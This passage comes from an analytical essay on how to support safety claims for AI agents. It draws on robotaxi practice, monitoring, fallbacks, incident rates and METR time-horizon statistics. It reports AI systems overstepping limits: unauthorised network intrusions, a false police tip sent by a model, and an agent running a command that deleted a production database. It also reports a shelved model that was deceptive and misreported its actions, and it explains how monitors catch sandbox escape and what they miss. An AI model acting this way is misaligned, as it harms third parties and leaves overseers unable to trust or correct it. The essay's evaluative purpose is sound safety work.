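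The model left its intended scope in 21% of runs, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The model was instructed to break into a computer network, so this rate can't serve as an estimate for an agent that handles refunds. The result does show that a capable model will sometimes leave its intended scope when no software confines it.

### The false police tip

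One of the October cases is harder to classify. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, which had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in the form, writing that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

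Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Part of the problem, then, was that somebody had set the limit wrongly. The limit was also only written in words, so whether it covered a false murder tip depended on how the model interpreted "destructive". Software that blocked all form submissions would have stopped the tip regardless of that interpretation.

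The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny puts that delay at two months. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

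### A successor that kept to its limits less well

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters report based on the Wall Street Journal's. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond the original request without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Astra did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised scope and the other of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

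OpenAI's decision is an argument for testing whether agents stay within their limits, because the company found the problem before customers did. It also shows that better models don't automatically stay within their limits more reliably.

The two failures are also worse together. If an agent exceeds its authority but describes its work accurately, an engineer has a chance to correct the problem. If the description is false, the engineer may not find out until a customer complains.

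### Limits set up wrongly

Setup mistakes led to Anthropic's more serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

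A car with a wrong map might make a similar mistake. In some ways the models behaved as one would hope, since they never strayed from the exercise and in some cases tried to stop it. But the wrong setup doesn't fully explain their behavior. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack.

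The loss of a course website in February 2026 is closer to everyday work. Its owner, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his alexeyondata newsletter. He was using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services and records what already exists in a "state file". Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing services and began to create duplicates. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

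While the agent was deleting them, Grigorev copied his old files across for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then proposed to finish the clean-up with the Terraform command that destroys everything listed in that file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it run. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and all the automatic backups he could see.

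Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake started it, but Grigorev blames himself more broadly for letting the agent run such commands at all. He had put both websites in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, against the agent's advice to keep them separate. His limit, "delete only the duplicates", was stated only in words, and the agent's permissions covered the live platform throughout.

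### How anyone would notice

A car can check whether it is still within its limits by comparing rainfall with a set threshold. The most important way an agent leaves its limits may be that one task turns into another, which no instrument measures. In Grigorev's case, a clean-up turned into the destruction of a live service, and each step looked like a sensible continuation of the last.

Several weaker signals are available.

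| Signal | What it can catch | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected tool calls | An agent that keeps trying something its permissions forbid | Harmful actions that its permissions allow |
| Amounts, such as calls made, money spent or records deleted | A sudden change of scale | One harmful action of ordinary size |
| First contact with a file, website or account that isn't on a list for the task | Spread into new areas | Misuse of something on the list |
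| A second model that reads the agent's actions | Some crossings for which nobody wrote a rule | Mistakes that both models make |
| The agent's own report | Doubts that the agent raises | Anything it overlooks or misreports |
| Complaints from outside | Harm that people notice | Everything else |

Checking amounts would have been enough in February. A rule that held back any command that would delete a live database would have stopped the agent, without anyone having to work out what it was trying to do.

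A monitor has to judge whether an agent's means are acceptable as well as whether it is still working on its original task. A second model that only checks the task every few steps might catch an agent that has followed an attacker's instructions. But it would have done little about most of the incidents above, because the agents were still pursuing the task they had been given.

Anthropic has built one monitor that resembles the kind in an automated car. It checks whether a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly obtains internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Internet access is a good condition to monitor because it is either present or absent, whereas whether a model "submitted a form that it shouldn't have" depends much more on the form.

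False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose an agent crosses a limit in 1 task in 1,000, and a monitor catches 90% of the crossings but also flags 1% of the tasks that stay within the limits. Over 100,000 tasks, the monitor raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 is real. An engineer who sees mostly false alarms may well dismiss a real one. If every alarm also stops the agent, 999 tasks are interrupted needlessly.

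Companies can tolerate more false alarms when they search old records, because a false alarm doesn't interrupt a running agent. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four hacking incidents. It didn't find the fourth, from January 2026, until August because the first search had left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, and found no further cases as serious. A search this large suggests that such incidents are rare, but it comes months too late to trigger a fallback.

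### Stopping halfway through

A car that leaves its ODD should come to a safe stop. The apparent equivalent for an agent is rejecting its next tool call, though whether that is safe depends on what the agent was doing.

Suppose an agent is converting a shop's prices from pounds to pence, and a monitor flags that the agent has left its operating limits after it has converted 30,000 of 50,000 products. If the shop's software still expects pounds, a converted £40 kettle costs £4,000. If the software has already switched to pence, an unconverted £40 kettle costs 40p.

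| Response | Effect on the shop | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Prices stay mixed until someone acts | Software that can reject the agent's calls |
| Undo | Prices return to pounds, but orders placed at wrong prices remain | An earlier copy, or a record of which products the agent converted |
| Hand over | An engineer can finish the change or reverse it, while customers keep seeing wrong prices | Someone available, and an accurate account of the work so far |

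Pausing is the quickest response, but the worst one here unless the shop also stops taking orders. Most databases can undo the changes automatically if they are grouped into a single transaction, which either completes or has no effect. An interruption halfway through would then restore the old prices. But if the agent saved its changes in batches, someone has to work out which products it had updated, because a stored price of 4,000 could be the price of a £40 kettle, already converted to pence, or of a £4,000 sofa, not yet converted.

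Undoing a mistake also gets harder as time passes, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone at all. There might be two wrong orders to cancel after a minute and 500 by morning, with some of the kettles already in the post.

Grigorev got his data back because Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the platform, found a backup that he couldn't see from his own account. AWS restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. He was lucky, because he hadn't known the backup existed. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control, and every night a program restores the latest one and checks that the database works. He also turned on deletion protection and no longer lets an agent run Terraform commands. The separate backups and nightly restores are the most useful changes for a safety claim, because a way to undo an agent's actions is dependable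 only if the agent can't delete it and somebody has tested it.

When an agent hands control to a person, that person may not have been paying attention, as in a Level 3 car. An engineer woken at three in the morning has to find out what the agent changed before intervening. A log kept by the tools is more reliable for this than the agent's own summary, especially if the model scores badly on reporting its actions.

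A better plan is to arrange the work so that the agent can stop safely at any point. The agent could write the prices in pence to a new column and leave the old one alone. The shop would keep using the old prices until the agent had filled in and checked all 50,000 new ones, then switch over in a single reversible step. If a monitor stopped the agent at product 30,000, customers wouldn't notice. The bug-fixing agent can also stop safely at any point, because it writes only to a separate working copy.

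An agent's minimal risk condition has to vary with the task, as J3016 allows for a car. Some tasks have no such condition. For example, if an agent has sent the wrong recall notice to half of 10,000 customers, neither stopping nor continuing is safe, and the best remedy is a correction email. A developer who wants to claim a safe fallback could exclude such tasks from the agent's operating limits, or require a person's approval before the first irreversible step.

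### When everything stops at once

Stopping out of caution can cause problems, as it did for Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation helped cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But when a car's software was uncertain, the car could send staff a request for confirmation before moving. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up. Some cars sat in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

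Asking for help was a reasonable fallback for one car. It failed because the same event affected the whole fleet while the number of people who could answer stayed the same. Suppose staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises this to 100, 600 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. These figures are invented, but any fallback that depends on a fixed number of people can be overwhelmed in the same way.

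Companies that run many agents could face the same problem. If a login service fails and 1,000 agents pause to ask for approval, a team that normally handles a few requests an hour will take days to clear them. Some agents will have stopped mid-task, perhaps after taking a website down for repairs. Testing the fallback on one agent at a time wouldn't reveal this, so developers would also need to trigger it on many agents at once.

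### Three numbers to measure

A developer could settle most of this for a particular agent by measuring how often it crosses a limit, how often someone or something detects the crossing in time, and how often the recovery works. If x is the share of tasks with a crossing, d the share of crossings detected in time and s the share of those followed by a full recovery, then the share of tasks with an unrepaired crossing is

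u = x × (1 − d × s).

Suppose the agent crosses a limit in 1% of tasks, the monitor detects 90% of the crossings in time, and recovery works in 95% of those cases. In 100,000 tasks, the agent would cross a limit 1,000 times. The monitor would detect 900 of these crossings in time, and the fallback would repair 855. That leaves 145 unrepaired crossings, or about 1 in 690 tasks. If all of them caused harm, the agent would exceed the sample claim's maximum of 1 in 1,000. Raising detection to 98% would reduce the rate of unrepaired crossings to about 1 in 1,450 tasks.

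To measure x, testers should give the agent ordinary tasks in which the permitted route fails and a forbidden one is open, since this is when persistence appears. They should count attempts to cross a limit as well as successes, and report separately on limits enforced by software and those only stated in instructions. They should repeat the tests with hostile text in the agent's inputs. To find setup errors, someone should separately try every forbidden action from inside the finished system.

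"In time" should mean before the first irreversible effect. That might allow hours for an edit to a working copy but less than a second for a payment. Testers can check this by deliberately creating situations that cross the agent's limits and timing the response. To test recovery, they can interrupt the agent at random steps, including halfway through a database change, and have someone else check whether the data are intact.

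There is more published evidence on x than on the other quantities, but much of it comes from old models or unusually harsh tests. The detection times of 81 days and seven months come from incidents that went wrong, so they don't show how quickly a good monitor usually detects a problem. There is even less evidence on recovery, and Grigorev's account is a single case in which the rescue came from outside. Until developers publish such measurements, a claim that an agent stays within its envelope is best supported where software enforces the limits, someone has tested the setup, and stopping at any step leaves no change half-finished.

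## Whether test results inside an envelope can support a numerical claim

The sample claim for the bug-fixing agent allows harm in at most 1 task in 1,000. To support that figure, a developer has to know how many tasks the agent has done, how many of them caused harm, and whether they resemble the tasks it will get next. Robotaxi companies can answer the first two questions fairly well because they record every mile and must report their crashes.

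### Counting tasks and harms

Crash rates can be measured per mile in any city and compared with the human rate there, even though a mile in San Francisco is more dangerous than a mile in Phoenix. Agent tasks have no common unit. Suppose two coding agents each cause harm in 20 of 10,000 tasks, but the first makes 150 tool calls per task and the second makes 15. Both cause harm in 1 in 500 tasks. Measured per tool call, the first causes harm once in 75,000 calls and the second once in 7,500, so the first looks ten times as safe.

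The right unit depends on who will use the figure. A shop choosing between an agent and an engineer needs to know the harm per bug fixed, while a shop with a refund agent may care more about money lost per £1,000 refunded. The developer also has to specify what counts as one task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats a task as a coherent piece of work that can't be trivially split, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A company that ignored such a rule could improve its record by counting every email in a mailing as a separate task.

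Harm is harder to define than a crash. The sample claim counts outages, lost data and disclosed secrets as harm. Another developer might exclude outages shorter than five minutes, or changes that an engineer reversed before customers noticed, and report a much lower rate of harm for the same agent.

Some laws require companies to report AI incidents, but they target more serious events. A 2025 California law on frontier AI requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident", which in most cases means death, injury or a catastrophic risk, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk and for the most capable general-purpose models. An agent that deletes a small company's database could fall outside both laws. Neither law requires a count of the tasks that agents complete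 without incident, so the reports couldn't be used to calculate an incident rate. The public knows about many smaller failures only because someone like Grigorev chose to write about them.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose an agent completes n test tasks without causing harm. If its true rate of harm is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

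(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. A developer needs about 3,000 tasks without harm to support a rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million to support 1 in a million. If one task causes harm, supporting 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 tasks. If two do, it takes about 6,300.

Good agents often fail this test. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half of what the sample claim allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without harm. Bad agents can also pass if the developer repeats the test. An agent that causes harm in exactly 1 task in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing once, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so the developer has to publish every attempt.

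Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same calculation to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American driving resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, about 12.5 years. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven just under 275 million miles without a human driver.

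Agent developers can also measure events that are more common than harm. The bug-fixing agent harms the shop when it proposes a harmful change and an engineer misses it. Suppose testers find 10 harmful proposals in 1,000 tasks, and engineers miss 10 of 200 harmful changes planted by the testers. The upper bounds on the two rates are about 1.7% and 8.4%, and both hold together with at least 90% confidence. Multiplying them gives an upper bound on harm of about 1 in 700 tasks. At the same confidence, 1,200 complete tasks without any harm would support a bound of only about 1 in 520. Measuring the two rates separately therefore supports a stronger claim from a similar number of tests, provided that the planted changes are as hard to spot as the agent's own.

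### Repeated runs and hostile users

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, and running the same task several times may not provide them. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026).

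A developer who follows METR's practice could get 3,000 runs from 500 tasks. If all six runs of a task always had the same result, these would be worth only 500 trials, enough to support a rate of about 1 in 167. For less extreme cases, a common approximation of the effective number of trials is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With six runs and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are worth about 857 trials, and the bound is about 1 in 286. METR's data concern success, and the correlation for harm could be higher or lower. Either way, 500 different tasks are better evidence than 100 tasks repeated five times.

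Hostile users cause a different problem, because they change the mix of requests after the test. Suppose a particular trick makes the shop's complaints agent issue a wrong refund half the time, and 1 complaint in 10,000 contains it. A test on 3,000 typical complaints has a 74% chance of missing it. In ordinary use, the trick causes a wrong refund in 1 complaint in 20,000, which hardly matters. Then someone posts the trick online, and soon 5% of complaints use it. The trick now causes a wrong refund in 1 complaint in 40, although the agent, its tools and its permissions have not changed.

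The shop can't fix this by testing more typical complaints. It has to state what share of complaints its figure assumes are attacks, and report separately how often skilled attackers succeed and how much they could gain. Software limits such as the £50 cap help most by restricting that gain.

### How long a task an agent can finish

Test tasks also need to be as long as the real ones. If each of an agent's tool calls has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, the agent will cause harm in about 1 in 3,300 tasks of 30 calls and about 1 in 670 tasks of 150 calls. A developer who tested only the short tasks could support the sample claim for an agent that doesn't meet it on the long ones. Splitting each long task into five short ones wouldn't reduce the total harm unless a review between them catches a problem.

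METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well agents perform on longer tasks. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

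A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A developer whose envelope limits tool calls or running time would therefore need separate data to convert a horizon into either limit.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, the estimate is at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that task set. It published a new assessment with longer tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish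 tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than the horizons. Most human times in the new task set are estimates, and even in the previous set, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

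The time a task takes humans also isn't a uniform measure of its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Horizons also transfer poorly to other kinds of work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) gives success rates for agents used by OpenAI's own staff. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks.

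*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Faisal puts the two real-work horizons at about 16 and nine minutes. The size of the gap is debatable, because Naam's METR-based figures come from a general capability score rather than from METR's own tests of those models, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even a much smaller gap would be a good reason to test an agent inside its own envelope. A shop can't use a horizon measured on METR's tasks as the length limit for its bug-fixing agent.

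### From 50% to 99%

A 50% success rate is low for most work. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The alternative is to extrapolate from the 50% horizon, which requires a theory of how failures build up.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest one. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

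S(t) = exp(−λt),

where λ is the constant failure rate, or hazard. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, so each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance at one hour has a 25% chance at two hours.

The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is its 50% horizon multiplied by ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or 0.32. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour therefore reaches 80% on tasks of about 19 minutes. For 99% success, the multiplier is 0.0145 and the task length is 52 seconds.

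Ord found that this formula fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes; METR's estimate was 15. A natural explanation for the formula is that a task is a chain of steps, and failing any one ruins it. But people did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

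In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a newer analysis that used a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6, while for people it was about 0.37.

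The table shows how much the choice of curve matters. All three curves give 50% success at one hour. The third is the type METR uses, with a typical slope.

| Curve | Length for 80% success | Length for 99% success | Success at two hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 25% |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 35% |
| Log-logistic with slope 1 | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 33% |

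Fitted to the real data, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve does. The log-logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull more plausible before considering the data. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

A falling curve may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The agent completes 45% of one-hour tasks, so a single constant hazard would predict 20% for two-hour tasks. Its actual rate is 36%, because it still completes most of the easy ones. Someone looking only at the averages would conclude that the agent became more reliable as it went on. Ord noted this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proves that curves of the kind METR fits can't rule it out.

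Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard is constant within each task. If it is, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. In the example, both are 36%. If the hazard falls during a task, the chance that both short runs succeed should be lower than the chance that the long run does, because both short runs include the risky start.

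Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For five leading models in the older data, the results pointed to a hazard that doesn't fall and may rise. In the newer data, 9 of 10 leading models gave the same result, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even a clear result could mean either that mistakes compound or that long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest. Researchers would need to run the same task at several lengths to find out which.

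### Finished tasks that do harm

All these curves measure whether an agent succeeds, and success is a poor guide to safety. The bug-fixing agent might fix a login error by removing the password check. The tests would pass, but anyone could log in. Another agent might use up its 150 calls and leave a half-written repair in its working copy, which counts as a failure but harms nobody. A more capable agent could score higher on METR's measure and cause more harm, for example by carrying out an attacker's request that its predecessor would have failed to complete.

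Researchers could fit the same kinds of curve to harm by recording whether and when the agent did something harmful in each run, but they would need many more runs than METR's 1,368 (six for each of 228 tasks). An agent that causes harm in 1 run in 1,000 would do so only once or twice in the whole set, too rarely to show whether longer tasks are more dangerous.

### What agents do in ordinary use

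Companies with many users get far more exposure from deployment than from any test. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, in Claude Code and in other companies' agents built on Anthropic's models.

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds before Claude finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and ambition explain part of it.

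New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A safety claim based on an engineer approving each step may therefore describe a customer's first month better than their second year. Anthropic argues against requiring approval of every action, and thinks what matters is whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

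Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by other companies' agents. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have some human involvement. 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a task of 150 calls would include about one irreversible action on average, though such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

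If someone had followed up all of these calls and found no harm, the 3/n rule would support a harm rate below 1 in 330,000 calls, assuming independence. Nobody did this follow-up, and the data don't allow it. Anthropic can't reliably link separate calls from the same customer's agent into one task. It often can't tell a real action from a simulated one, so an apparent theft of data may be a security test. A person may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The classifier also tended to report human involvement where there was none. Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people again shows that companies can count exposure on a large scale, but finding out what happened afterwards is harder.

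### When the model changes

Even a well-supported figure applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its released version, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The next planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was shelved, did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a test of staying within scope. A customer who assumed each new model would match the previous one would have been far too pessimistic about GPT-6 Astra and too optimistic about GPT-6.1 Astra. Under the 3/n rule, even a 0% result from 100 attempts, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%.

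Driving has the same problem, as Waymo's school-bus violations showed, but carmakers can manage it better. Waymo writes its own software, decides when to release it, and can run a new version in simulation first. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, also requires carmakers to assess whether an update affects a vehicle's approval. A shop that uses another company's language model may have little say in when the developer retires the old version.

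The shop would also need 30 weeks to collect new evidence from 3,000 clean tasks if it has 100 bugs a week, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. Rerunning old tasks is faster. A clean rerun of 500 different tasks would show that the new version's rate is probably below 1 in 167, which is enough to catch a drastic change but not to restore a claim of 1 in 1,000.

A sensible compromise is to start each new version in a tighter envelope. The bug-fixing agent could spend its first weeks on the "suggest only" setting with 30 calls per task, then regain its full permissions as clean results accumulate. Waymo expands into new cities in a similar way, but a robotaxi company rarely has to start over because a supplier has changed the driving software.

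### A comparison with people

Test results can support a claim of 1 in 1,000, at least for ordinary use, for a single agent with a fixed version, a narrow job and a steady supply of similar tasks. A claim of 1 in a million for such an agent would require a software limit that makes the harm impossible. Figures for general-purpose agents would mean little at present because companies count different things.

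The first requirement is a shared definition of harm for each kind of work. For coding agents, it might cover outages longer than a minute, lost data that nobody can restore within a day, and any disclosure of customer data. The second requirement is a count of exposure that includes the tasks that went well and is broken down by the agent's version, tools, permissions and length of task. Without that breakdown, a company could hide a dangerous use among millions of trivial ones.

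The third requirement is a human benchmark, because engineers also cause outages. Suppose engineers cause harm in 1 bug fix in 500 and the agent in 1 in 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 23,500 bug fixes in each group. Few companies fix that many bugs in a year, so several would have to pool their records and define harm in the same way. They would also have to assign bugs at random, because the agent will look safer than it is if engineers keep the difficult ones.
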